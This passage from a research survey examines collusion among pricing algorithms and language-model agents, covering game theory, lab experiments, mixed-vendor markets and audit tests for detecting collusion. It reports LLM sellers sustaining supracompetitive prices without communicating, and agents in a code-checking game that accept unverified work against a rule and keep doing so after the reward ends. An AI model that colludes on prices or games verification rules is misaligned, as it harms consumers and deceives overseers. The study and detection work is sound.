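These numbers hold only if every seller sees every deviation at once. If sellers change prices daily but take a month to discover a rival's secret discount, the cheater keeps the whole market for a month, and the limit falls from 3,650 to 120. The limit depends on the time between cheating and retaliation, which frequent price changes shorten only if sellers detect cheating just as quickly.

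Meeting the condition is also not enough to produce a cartel. Competitive pricing is an equilibrium of the repeated game too, however patient the sellers are, and thousands of sellers would still have to settle on a common price. Language models seem to sustain collusion only among far fewer sellers. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, gave pricing decisions to copies of DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model, and told them to maximize profit over a long horizon. Prices ended 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five.

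### Near-continuous play in the laboratory

Friedman and Oprea tested how the action interval affects people. Pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each player earned 10 points if both cooperated and 4 or 8 if both defected. A player who defected alone got 14 or 18, and the other got nothing. Each match lasted 60 seconds, and the computer then paired everyone with someone new.

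In the continuous version, players could switch their choice at any moment, saw the other player's switches almost immediately, and earned points second by second. In another version, the computer divided the minute into eight equal parts and revealed the players' choices only at the end of each part. In the one-shot version, only the choice at the end of the minute counted.

Once behavior settled, after about a dozen matches, both players cooperated nearly 80% of the time in the continuous version, about 30% when the match was divided into eight parts, and almost never in the one-shot version. Under most of the payoff settings, the median cooperation rate in continuous play was about 90%. Friedman and Oprea then ran sessions with matches divided into 2 to 60 parts. Cooperation rose almost in a straight line as the parts became shorter, and one-second parts came close to the continuous version.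 Match length and the money at stake stayed the same throughout, so the difference came from how often players could react.

The condition on δ can't explain this result, because everyone knew when the match would end. In the last part, defecting is best because nobody can retaliate. Players who expect defection in the last part have no reason to cooperate in the part before it. The same reasoning applies to every earlier part, so by this reasoning the students should never have cooperated.

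Friedman and Oprea draw instead on an argument by the economist Roy Radner about players who accept slightly less than the best possible result. Suppose a player plans to cooperate until just before the end, but to defect for good if the other player defects first. Compared with defecting one step before the other player, this plan loses at most (*x* + *y* − 10)/*T* points per part on average, where *x* is the payoff from defecting alone, *y* is the payoff from mutual defection, and *T* is the number of parts. With the least favorable payoffs, 18 and 8, the maximum loss is 2 points for slow players, who have eight parts, and 0.27 for fast players, who have sixty.

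The experiment supports the usual view that acting faster makes collusion easier, but its conditions favored collusion. Each match had only two players, and each could see exactly what the other was doing.

### When rivals see each other only through noise

In the formula δ = exp(−*r*Δ), halving the interest rate *r* has the same effect as halving the interval between actions, Δ. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, showed that the effects differ when participants have only imperfect evidence of what the others did. A lower interest rate still helps cooperation, but when the rate is low, letting participants act more often or giving them information sooner reduces the scope for cooperation.

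In 2007, Sannikov and Skrzypacz proved a stronger result in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*. In their model, two firms make the same product and choose how much to produce. Neither firm sees the other's output, but both see the market price, which depends on total output and on random shocks that arrive continuously. As the time between the firms' decisions shrinks toward zero, the highest profit they can sustain falls to the competitive level.

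Their numerical example shows why. The average price is 1 minus total output, and production costs nothing. Two firms that split the monopoly output produce 0.25 each, for an average price of 0.5. A firm that cheats does best by producing 0.375, which lowers the average price to 0.375. Over a year, random shocks typically move the average price by about 0.03, so a drop of 0.125 is easy to detect. Over a month, the typical random movement is about 0.10, and over a day about 0.57, more than four times the effect of cheating.

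Acting faster makes collusion harder because of false alarms. Weaker evidence would do no harm by itself, since a firm that cheats for a day also gains only a day's extra profit. But the firms deter cheating by starting a price war whenever the price drops below some cutoff, and sometimes bad luck alone takes it there. When intervals are short, the risk of a false alarm in each one shrinks only about as fast as the square root of its length. If the firms act 100 times as often, the risk per interval falls to roughly a tenth, but there are 100 times as many intervals, so the firms fight about ten times as many needless price wars a year. When the intervals are short enough, these wars wipe out everything the firms gain from colluding. In the example, with an interest rate of 10% and 100 moves a year, collusion adds at most 1.5% to competitive profits, whereas a share of the full monopoly profit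 would add 12.5%.

Judging each other once a month instead of daily doesn't prevent overproduction, because each firm can still watch the price and change its output every day. If prices are high early in the month, a price war is unlikely and a firm can overproduce safely. If they are low, someone has to cut output to prevent a war, and each firm expects the other to bear part of that cost. Both therefore overproduce from the beginning. Side payments also fail, because the firms can infer only total output from the price. If a low price requires one firm to compensate the other, the recipient gains by pushing the price down.

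Real cartels have found ways around this. Sannikov and Skrzypacz describe the producers of lysine, an amino acid, who first tried to maintain a target price but could only accuse one another when it fell. They then had their trade association collect each company's monthly output, and any company that had sold more than its quota had to buy from those that had sold less. The individual figures showed who had cheated, and monthly data was less noisy than daily data.

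Collusion can also survive at high speed if cheating shows up as sudden events, such as a customer revealing a rival's secret discount. Such an event is unlikely in any short interval, but cheating makes it more likely by the same factor however short the interval is, so the event remains equally strong evidence. This works only if the events are signs of cheating. If they are signs of good behavior, the firms have to punish each other when no event occurs, which is the usual outcome in a short interval whether or not anyone is cheating.

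Limited capacity can also make collusion easier if the firms can make side payments. One firm produces the whole monopoly output, which uses all its capacity, and gives the profit to the other, which produces nothing. They swap roles in the next period. The active firm has no spare capacity to cheat with, and the idle firm would only reduce its own income by producing.

Whether speed helps software agents collude therefore depends on what they can observe. Sellers on public websites can usually read each other's prices exactly, so fast reactions strengthen their threats. Suppliers whose agents negotiate discounts in private are closer to the noisy case. Limiting how often agents may act could make collusion harder for the website sellers but easier for the suppliers.

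The impossibility result also applies only to agents that exploit profitable deviations. Some Q-learning sellers, such as those Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied, keep prices high because they never try the more profitable move. They do not rely on detecting cheating, so noise does not necessarily undo their high prices in the same way.

Laboratory evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence that speed helps collusion when actions are visible. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2012), in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, had 96 students play a simplified version with two possible output levels and a noisy price. Depending on the session, students could change their output every period, every two periods or every three. The payoffs made collusion an equilibrium only with the two-period interval. Students chose the cooperative output 25% of the time with the one-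 and two-period intervals and 21% with the three-period interval, and the differences were not statistically significant. The experiment did not show the large advantage of speed that Friedman and Oprea found.

The students played the game seven times with different partners. At first they cooperated most when they could act every period. With experience, cooperation declined at the one-period and three-period intervals but not at the two-period interval. In the last two games, the two-period interval produced the most cooperation, as the theory predicts, although its lead over the one-period interval was small enough to be due to chance.

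### A fast seller facing a slow one

In the cases described so far, all participants in a market act equally often, but online shops often don't. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied five large online retailers of allergy medicines. Two changed prices within an hour, one did so once a day, and two did so once a week. The fastest retailers responded quickly when slower ones changed their prices. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

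Brown and MacKay explain these differences with a model in which nobody colludes in the strict sense. The fast seller charges whatever is most profitable given the slow seller's current price. The slow seller knows that if it cuts its price on Sunday, the fast seller will follow within the hour, so the cut will win few customers. It also knows that if it raises its price, the fast seller will find it profitable to raise its own a little too. The slow seller therefore charges more than it would if both set prices at the same time, and the fast seller stays slightly below it.

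The effect is large in the two-seller game from the previous section. Suppose one seller keeps its price fixed for so long that the other's reaction time hardly matters. The slow seller's best price under the demand formula is about 1.65, and the fast seller responds with about 1.55, both above the Nash price of 1.47. The slow seller earns 23.7 a round and the fast one 29.7, compared with 22.29 each when they set prices at the same time. Their average profit corresponds to a collusion index of about 0.39, close to the 0.43 that two GPT-5.2 sellers reached. Both sellers gain from the difference in speed, so neither has a reason to match the other's speed. Brown and MacKay reach the same conclusion for sellers that can choose how often to set prices.

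In real markets the effect may be smaller. In a 2021 draft, Brown and MacKay fitted their model to the five retailers and estimated by simulation that pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, compared with a market in which all five set prices simultaneously. The 30% price gap might also have other causes, since retailers that change prices weekly may differ from faster ones in their customers or service.

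Higher competitive profits can even make a cartel in the strict sense less stable, because members lose less if it collapses. If πn, the competitive profit in the condition on δ, rises from 22.29 to the fast seller's 29.7 and the other profits stay the same, the threshold rises from 0.39 to 0.64. This increase hardly matters to a pair of sellers that set prices every day, but it could matter to a large cartel or one with slow monitoring.

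Prices can rise further if every seller uses a formula that depends on its rivals' prices. Brown and MacKay show that simple linear formulas can support prices as high as a full cartel's. They also mention two Amazon booksellers whose formulas were badly matched. One priced a book about flies at 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other priced it at 1.270589 times the first's. Each pair of updates raised both prices by about 27%, until the book cost nearly $24 million.

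A fast seller can also choose a reaction rule that pushes its rival's price up, instead of always making the most profitable immediate response. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, analyze a seller that picks the most profitable rule its rival will still accept. They find that one such seller can raise prices substantially even if its rival cares only about short-run profit and cannot collude. The fast seller can earn more than its share of a cartel's profits, and consumers can end up worse off than under collusion. As with the fixed lottery in the work of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, one seller's commitment changes what is profitable for the other, but this commitment works through fast reactions, whereas the lottery never reacts.

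### Time to coordinate and time to respond

Agents that act more often coordinate sooner in calendar time, because the time they take is the number of rounds they need multiplied by the interval between actions. The number of rounds varies widely between kinds of agent. Q-learning sellers took hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, whereas the language models that Fish and colleagues tested reached high prices within 300-round runs. Three hundred rounds take about ten months at one price a day, twelve and a half days at one price an hour, and five hours at one price a minute. Agents that can send messages may need only a few rounds. Those in Anthropic's experiment had agreed on price floors by round 3.

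Coordination takes longer when the sellers are less alike or more numerous. Keppo and colleagues found that a larger and a smaller version of the same kind of language model took substantially longer to coordinate than two equal models, though their prices ended up almost as high, at 21% above the competitive level. Adding a third seller also slowed coordination, even though prices ended up higher.

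When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learning seller, the two reached no lasting coordination within 1,000 rounds. Prices ended 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learner's strategy was frozen and 8% above it when the Q-learner kept learning. Keppo and colleagues suggest that a Q-learner cannot interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate. For the Q-learner that kept learning, 1,000 rounds may also have been too few to learn to coordinate.

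Overseers work much more slowly than agents, and cartel investigations commonly take years. Even finding out that prices have risen can take that long. German petrol stations began widely adopting pricing software in 2017, and margins started to rise only about a year after all the competing stations in a local market had adopted it. Assad and colleagues had their first results by 2020 and published them in a journal in 2024, and they did not have to prove a case in court.

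Suppose an authority needs three years to investigate a market and stop the collusion. Language-model sellers that need 300 rounds to coordinate would take about ten months if they set prices once a day, which leaves 26 months of high prices. If they set prices every minute, they would take only five hours. At that speed, even Q-learning sellers that need 500,000 rounds could coordinate within the first year and keep prices high for the other two.

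## Is collusion among software agents more stable than among people?

### How long human cartels last

Levenstein and Suslow's *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) reviewed studies of cartels in many industries and found that they lasted about five years on average. Many broke up within a year, while many others lasted between five and ten years, and some lasted for decades. These figures cover only detected cartels, and nobody knows whether undetected ones last longer. Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* collects published estimates of the share of cartels that authorities uncover, and most fall between 10% and 33%.

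Levenstein and Suslow found that cheating ends cartels only occasionally, although Stigler had expected secret price cuts to be the main threat. More often, cartels end because high prices attract new competitors or because members can't agree on how to adjust their deal when conditions change. Cartels that last tend to build an organization. Their members sell through a joint agency, for example, or report their sales regularly to one another or to a third party.

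In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) examined 81 international cartels convicted in the United States or the European Union since 1990. The third that compensated members whose sales differed from their agreed share were significantly less likely to break up, while cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. They conclude that "[c]artels that have to punish are not stable cartels." Retaliation did not necessarily cause the collapse, since it may be a sign of a quarrel that was already under way.

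Experiments with pricing software mostly leave out these two causes of failure, because no newcomer arrives and conditions rarely change enough to require a new deal. Researchers have mainly tested whether collusion survives when participants differ from one another or when one is replaced.

### Partners that differ

Early evidence suggested that machine collusion was fragile. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pricing programs together and then matched them with rivals they had not trained with. Collusion consistently broke down because each program had fitted its strategy to one particular partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso later found the same for their frozen Q-learning sellers. Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that restricting the strategies the programs could learn made collusion more robust, because it left less room to fit a particular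 partner.

Language models don't train against one particular rival before they start, so they might cope better with an unfamiliar one. Keppo and colleagues tested how far two sellers could differ and still keep prices high. In their benchmark, both sellers ran the same 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, saw each other's past prices, and had a discount factor of 0.95 in their instructions. All ten runs converged at a price of about $1.80, between the competitive price of $1.47 and the monopoly price of $1.92. Convergence took 195 rounds on average, including the 100 consecutive rounds in which the two prices had to stay within 5% of each other.

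Keppo and colleagues then changed one seller at a time, again with ten runs for each change:

| Change to one seller | Average price | Above competitive price | Rounds to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Values only current profit | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Cannot see the rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Runs a smaller model (14 billion parameters) | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |
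| Is a frozen Q-learner | $1.51 | 2% | Never |
| Is a Q-learner that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% | Never |

The price of $1.62 with one impatient seller may not result from collusion in the strict sense. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient seller charged about $1.65 and the impatient one about $1.60. These prices are close to what a slow seller and a fast one would charge in the same game without any threats, and a patient seller that has learned how an impatient rival responds is in much the same position as the slow one.

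Hiding prices from one seller weakens collusion because the other can then undercut it safely. In the model that Keppo and colleagues use, a seller's temptation to cheat depends on the chance that its rival notices. With the profits from the two-seller game, the discount factor needed for collusion rises from 0.39 to about 0.87 if the rival notices only one price cut in ten. The experiment went much as the model predicts. In the run they describe, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60. The other tried a higher price, got no response, and settled at $1.55.

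These experiments show whether collusion forms between unlike sellers, but not how long it lasts, because Keppo and colleagues ended each run as soon as prices converged. They also understate how high prices stayed in larger markets, because they compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Their own demand formula gives a competitive price of about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Prices therefore ended about 46% above the competitive price with three sellers, 23% with four and 15% with five, instead of the reported 36%, 11% and 3%. Adding sellers beyond three still lowers prices, but with five language models they stayed well above the competitive level.

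How fragile collusion is also depends on the model. Keppo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition. Two patient sellers reached a price of $2.31, well above the monopoly price. The price was $2.00 when one seller was impatient and $2.09 when one could not see its rival's prices. These differences between sellers lowered the price here too, but it stayed above the monopoly price.

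### Four vendors' models in one market

Competing firms may also buy their models from different companies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put four sellers in the same kind of market and gave each one a low-cost model from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) or DeepSeek, set to the lowest reasoning level the vendor allows. The sellers could not communicate. Lee tested 11 mixes of models, running each mix 20 times for 200 rounds, and measured the collusion index over the last 50 rounds. Lee counted a run as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 rounds.

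| Models in the market | Average collusion index | Settled runs, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 2 |
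| All four | 0.02 | 5 |

Buyers in the GPT-only market got a poor deal despite its negative index. Prices averaged 2.62, above the monopoly price of 2.05, and the sellers earned little because those prices drove customers away.

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The average index was 0.31 across the mixed markets and 0.40 across the single-model markets, a gap that could easily be chance. Only the market with all four models was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market, and half of its runs ended near the competitive price. But Lee compared seven mixed markets with their single-model counterparts, which raises the odds that one would stand out by luck. After a correction for this, the result was barely significant on one statistical test and not significant on the other.

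How each model sets prices helps explain the pattern. Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude sellers at 2.50. Both lowered their prices for about 30 rounds and then almost stopped changing them. In markets that paired Gemini with Claude or DeepSeek, prices started high and settled high. GPT sellers adjusted to their rivals throughout, and prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without them.

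Once prices had settled, they stayed high even though sellers rarely punished rivals for undercutting them. After round 30, Gemini sellers that had just been undercut lowered their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18% of the time. In the market that Gemini shared with DeepSeek, the DeepSeek sellers charged about six cents less and earned an index of 0.87, while the Gemini sellers earned 0.59 and mostly kept their prices unchanged. Human firms that lost this much to their partners would probably demand a new deal, and such disputes are among the most common reasons that human cartels fail.

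Lee's results don't contradict those of Keppo and colleagues. A seller that is impatient or can't see prices behaves differently from its rival in a way that affects collusion. Two models from different vendors may both tend to keep prices high, and collusion can then be as stable in a market with both models as in a market with only one of them.

### Replacing a partner

In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues and by Lee, the participants stayed the same throughout each run. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) replaced participants after collusion had formed, though mainly in a work-checking game instead of a market. Two language-model agents each check a short piece of code for bugs and then decide whether to accept the other's result. A rule says that an agent may accept only after reading the complete log of the other's work. The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but a message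 holds only 200, so the agents cannot read a complete log and every acceptance breaks the rule. But each agent earns 10 points when its verdict on the other's work is correct, so accepting usually earns points. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept.

For each of three models, Cahyono saved 15 pairs' histories at the second joint acceptance. He then resumed the same histories under different conditions, so that any difference came from the change and not from how the collusion had begun. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted:

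| Change after collusion formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward ends, with a notice to the agents | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty for each acceptance | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward ends, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward ends, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
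| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Reward continues, both agents replaced | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded. The reward was therefore necessary to start the behavior but not to keep it going.

Replacing one agent after the reward ended stopped joint acceptance only because the newcomer followed the rule. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. If the reward continued, the newcomer soon learned to accept unverified work too. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. With Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always colluded within five episodes, whether or not one original agent remained. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs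 in which the newcomer was a different model, so unlike collusion between the Q-learning sellers, it did not depend on a particular partner.

In a smaller test with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that remembered recent collusion did not keep colluding unless they also remembered being rewarded for it. Over the ten episodes after the reward ended, pairs that kept their full history still colluded 72% of the time. Pairs that remembered only their last two episodes stopped at once. Pairs that remembered the last five colluded at first, then stopped as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory.

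This kind of collusion is easier to sustain than a cartel, however, because an agent gains nothing by cheating on its partner and secretly returning to the rule. It earns points for judging correctly, regardless of what its partner decides. Accepting a summary is also a sensible response to a rule that nobody can follow. When Cahyono let the agents send complete logs and planted faulty work, agents with a history of collusion accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. The behavior that persisted looks more like a shared habit than an agreement enforced by threats. The habit was also weaker when five GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code. In that task, a notice that the reward had ended reduced joint acceptance to 1 in 25 episodes.

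Cahyono also tried the design in the two-seller market that Fish and colleagues used, but the pilot was too small and too odd to settle anything, and he does not treat it as a usable test. Three of five markets had colluded by round 30, and he continued each of these for ten more rounds. Prices stayed in the collusive range in all 30 added rounds when both sellers remained, in 9 of 30 after he replaced one, and in 1 of 30 after he replaced both. These drops don't show that collusion is fragile, because the new sellers opened above the monopoly price and so pushed prices out of the range by raising them.

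### Commitment by code

In all of these experiments, a participant has to guess what its partner will do. Software could in principle remove the guesswork, because a program can read another program before acting. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) analyzes this case. Each player submits a program, every program receives the text of the others as input, and the programs then play the game once.

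The two-seller game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if each seller can choose only the monopoly price of 1.92 or the competitive price of 1.47. Seller 1's profit is the first number in each cell:

| | Seller 2 charges 1.92 | Seller 2 charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 charges 1.92 | 33.75, 33.75 | about 12, about 37 |
| Seller 1 charges 1.47 | about 37, about 12 | 22.29, 22.29 |

In a single round, a seller earns more by charging 1.47 than 1.92, whichever of the two prices its rival charges. If the rival charges 1.92, the seller earns 37 instead of 33.75. If the rival charges 1.47, the seller earns 22.29 instead of 12. Two sellers that choose prices directly therefore both charge 1.47.

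Now suppose that each seller submits this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, charge 1.92. Otherwise, charge 1.47." The texts match, so both charge 1.92 and earn 33.75. If one seller submits any other program, its rival charges 1.47, and the seller that switched can earn at most 22.29. Neither seller gains by changing its program alone, so the pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium. It supports the monopoly price in one round, even if the sellers place no value on future profits, because the programs punish cheating in the same round.

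Tennenholtz's result makes collusion possible but not certain, since two programs that always charge 1.47 are also in equilibrium. The matching rule is also very brittle, because one extra space in either program's text brings both prices down. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a sturdier program in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019). With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates outright, which in this game means charging 1.92. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and charges the same price. Two such programs both charge 1.92 even if their texts differ, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that cooperates outright, and every program before it in the chain copies that price. Undercutting still doesn't pay, since a program that always charges 1.47 earns only about 23 on average against Oesterheld's program.

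Pricing agents in use would need several things they mostly lack. Each would have to see its rival's program, which for a language model includes its weights, instructions and memory, and companies usually keep these secret. Reading them would not be enough because, as Keppo and colleagues point out, even the best current methods cannot fully explain how a language model turns its inputs into outputs. A seller could run a copy of its rival's model to see what it does, but a model's output is often partly random, so the copy might set a different price from the original. The seller would also need proof that the program it examined is the one that will set the price, and that the owner can't swap it afterwards.

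A smart contract (a program on a public blockchain that anyone can read and that runs as written) meets some of these requirements. The more realistic danger may therefore be that language-model agents put a short pricing rule in such a contract and let the rule set the price. The market experiments described so far provide no evidence about how often agents would do this, because no seller in them could read its rival's program.

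### Memory, patience and the missing whistleblower

On present evidence, software agents keep colluding more reliably than people when nothing around them changes, but a change that people would hardly notice can end their collusion or start it again. Their collusion lasts partly because an agent's record stays until someone deletes it, whereas human cartels lose people who know the arrangement. Deleting part of the record may not help. In the main experiment, Cahyono removed past messages, private notes or the reasons for each verdict, and collusion continued in eight of nine combinations of model and missing part. The operator can still delete the whole record, but this also erases any useful knowledge the agent had gained.

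It is less certain that patience makes collusion among agents more stable. Levenstein and Suslow found that firms near bankruptcy are too impatient to maintain collusion. *Price Fixing Hits Home*, a study of more than 500 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, reports that cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high. Neither pressure affects an agent unless its owner rewrites its instructions, and models respond differently to such instructions. When Keppo and colleagues told both DeepSeek sellers to value only current profit, prices fell to the competitive level. The GPT-4 sellers that Fish and colleagues tested kept their prices just as high under a similar instruction.

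Replacing employees with software also removes people who might go to the authorities. The lysine cartel collapsed in 1995 after Mark Whitacre, an executive at one of its members, helped the FBI investigate it. The general effect of potential whistleblowers on how long cartels last is less clear. *Price Fixing Hits Home* reports that a stronger amnesty policy for cartel members that confess had no significant effect on breakups, although fewer cartels may have formed under it. Software agents may also disclose collusion when asked. In a side experiment with GPT-6-Luna, Cahyono had an auditor ask each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log and warn that the partner would lose 10 points if it had not. The colluding agents told the truth all 60 times. However, he tested only ten histories of one model, and an operator who benefits from collusion has little reason to ask.

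Collusion among software agents is brittle mainly because the model or its instructions can change. Lee collected his data on two consecutive days in September 2026, and in the market with Gemini and GPT the average index was 0.05 on the first day and 0.65 on the second. Lee can't rule out that a vendor changed a model overnight, although one gap of this size among 11 markets could also be chance. If an update was responsible, it made collusion stronger. The wording of the instructions can matter even more. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, without saying how, the average price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, just above cost. A firm that profits from high prices has no incentive to add such an instruction, and outsiders can't easily check whether it has.

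Entry by new rivals is one of the main reasons that human cartels fail, but it is the least tested threat to collusion among software agents. Keppo and colleagues compared markets with two to five sellers, but all the sellers were present from the first round. A newcomer that arrives after prices have risen would face sellers that have long cooperated and have never been undercut by an outsider. If those sellers have largely stopped reacting to price cuts, as Lee's Gemini and Claude sellers had, the newcomer could take many of their customers while most prices stayed high.

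## How can collusion among software agents be detected?

Members of human cartels sometimes go to the authorities, but pricing programs don't, so investigators need other evidence. They can look at market prices, examine a seller's records, force one agent to cheat on the others and watch how they respond, or read what the agents write.

### Prices and bids

A high price doesn't prove collusion, partly because an outsider rarely knows what the competitive price would be. In the two-seller game that Fish and colleagues used, a price of 1.80 is far above the competitive price of 1.47. But if each product cost 1.33 to make instead of 1, and buyers valued it 0.33 more, 1.80 would be the competitive price. An authority that sees only prices can't tell these two markets apart.

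Even an authority that knows costs and demand can misjudge whether sellers are colluding. A slow seller and a fast one can reach a collusion index of about 0.39 without any threat, so a price above the competitive level doesn't prove collusion. A price near that level doesn't rule it out either. When Agrawal and colleagues let sellers exchange messages, the sellers showed signs of coordination, yet their average trade price was barely above the competitive level.

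Economists who study rigged auctions look for patterns in the bids that honest competition would not produce, a test they call a screen. Porter and Zona's *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions* (1992) examined bids for highway construction contracts on Long Island in the early 1980s. Members of a bidding ring apparently met before an auction to choose one serious bidder and its bid, and other members then often submitted phony higher bids.

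An honest firm's bid depends on its costs. A firm with a large backlog of work, for example, has less spare capacity for another job. Cost measures such as backlog helped explain both the bids of firms outside the ring and the order of those bids from lowest to highest. Porter and Zona reported in the published version that the order of the ring's higher bids was unrelated to costs. The comparison was possible only because some firms had stayed out of the ring.

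A second screen needs no honest firms for comparison. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) found that winning bids in Japanese procurement auctions tended to be isolated, with surprisingly few losing bids just above them. Suppose the lowest bidder wins and receives what it bid, and a firm wins 20 of the 100 contracts it bids on. If the next-lowest bid was at least 3% higher each time, the firm could have raised all its bids by 2%, won the same 20 contracts and received 2% more for each. A firm that competes for profit should eventually notice this. A cartel has a reason to leave the gap, because losers that bid well above the chosen winner can't win by accident.

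Extreme forms of the pattern are inconsistent with competition, whatever the bidders know about one another. *Data Driven Regulation* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of this work, calls a test "safe" if competitive bidders are certain to pass it. Failing a safe test is strong evidence that a bidder is not competing, but passing proves little, because a careful cartel can also pass.

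Some suspicious patterns have innocent explanations that a test for collusion must rule out. If firms take turns winning, they may have agreed to rotate, or each winner may be too busy to bid low on the next job. In *Using Close Bids to Detect Cartels in Procurement Auctions*, Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2019) address this by looking only at auctions where the winning and losing bids were nearly tied. Under competition, firms that barely win and firms that barely lose should have had similar backlogs before the auction. If the two groups still differ systematically, cost differences are a poor explanation for the pattern.

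Firms can also learn to evade a screen for collusion. Kawai and Nakabayashi tracked firms whose bids stopped failing a bid-rigging test after an intervention, and concluded that the firms were still colluding but had started to hide the evidence.

Software agents pose a further problem for screens that look for staged bids, because agents that have learned to keep prices high don't arrange phony bids. The test for isolated winning bids could still work, because it checks whether a bidder passed up an easy profit, regardless of how the bidders coordinated.

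### Could the seller have earned more?

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) apply a similar idea to pricing programs. They count a seller as non-collusive if its prices are close to the most profitable response to the market, including its rivals' prices.

For each round, the seller records the probability its program assigned to each possible price, the price it drew, and how much it sold. The auditor uses these records to estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices. Suppose a program charges 1.66 in 5% of rounds and sells 40 units each time. The auditor divides 40 by 0.05 and enters 800 for those rounds and zero for the rest. The average over all rounds is 40, the correct figure for sales at 1.66. This works even if market conditions change, because the program chooses at random when to charge 1.66.

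The auditor next measures the kind of regret that no-swap-regret algorithms avoid, using replacement rules such as "charge 1.66 whenever you charged 1.92". Write *p* for the price charged, σ(*p*) for its replacement and *c* for the seller's cost. The regret for a rule is the average over all rounds of

(σ(*p*) − *c*) × sales at σ(*p*) − (*p* − *c*) × sales at *p*.

The auditor takes the most profitable rule. If the seller's cost is uncertain, the auditor uses the plausible cost that gives the lowest estimated regret. The seller passes if its estimated regret plus a margin for error is no more than twice a target level *r*. With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most *r* will very probably pass. A seller whose true regret is at least 2*r* at every plausible cost will very probably fail.

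Two sellers that both charge the monopoly price of 1.92 would fail the test if the auditor knew their cost was 1, because each could have earned about 7 more per round by undercutting the other. The calculation uses the rival's recorded prices, so it leaves out any later retaliation. A seller therefore fails whether it avoids undercutting for fear of a price war or has never tried undercutting, and an authority can't use the test to distinguish the two cases.

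The auditor must consider rules that replace one price with another, as well as single fixed prices, because a seller may know something about its customers. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, buyers' values for two products are distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. Seller 1 has a cost of 0.1 and can recognize buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. Seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 charges the low-value buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, which earns it about 0.178 per buyer. The best single price would earn about 0.177, so the seller has no regret by the weaker standard, which considers only single prices. But if it kept the 0.30 price and replaced 0.66 with 0.60, it would earn about 0.191.

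The test can partly miss high prices that arise without threats. In the market that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues studied, the learning program can pass because it responds well to its rival's fixed lottery. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) point out in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that the rival would fail. An authority therefore has to audit every seller, including those whose prices don't react to anything. Hartline, Wang and Zhang also construct a market in which both sellers charge supracompetitive prices in a substantial share of rounds but would still pass the weaker test based on single prices.

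A slow seller and a fast one could probably both pass the test, despite their high prices. If a round lasts as long as the slow seller keeps its price, the slow seller's sales already reflect the fast seller's reaction. Its records would then correctly show that a lower price would not have earned more. The fast seller would pass because it already charges the most profitable price given the slow seller's.

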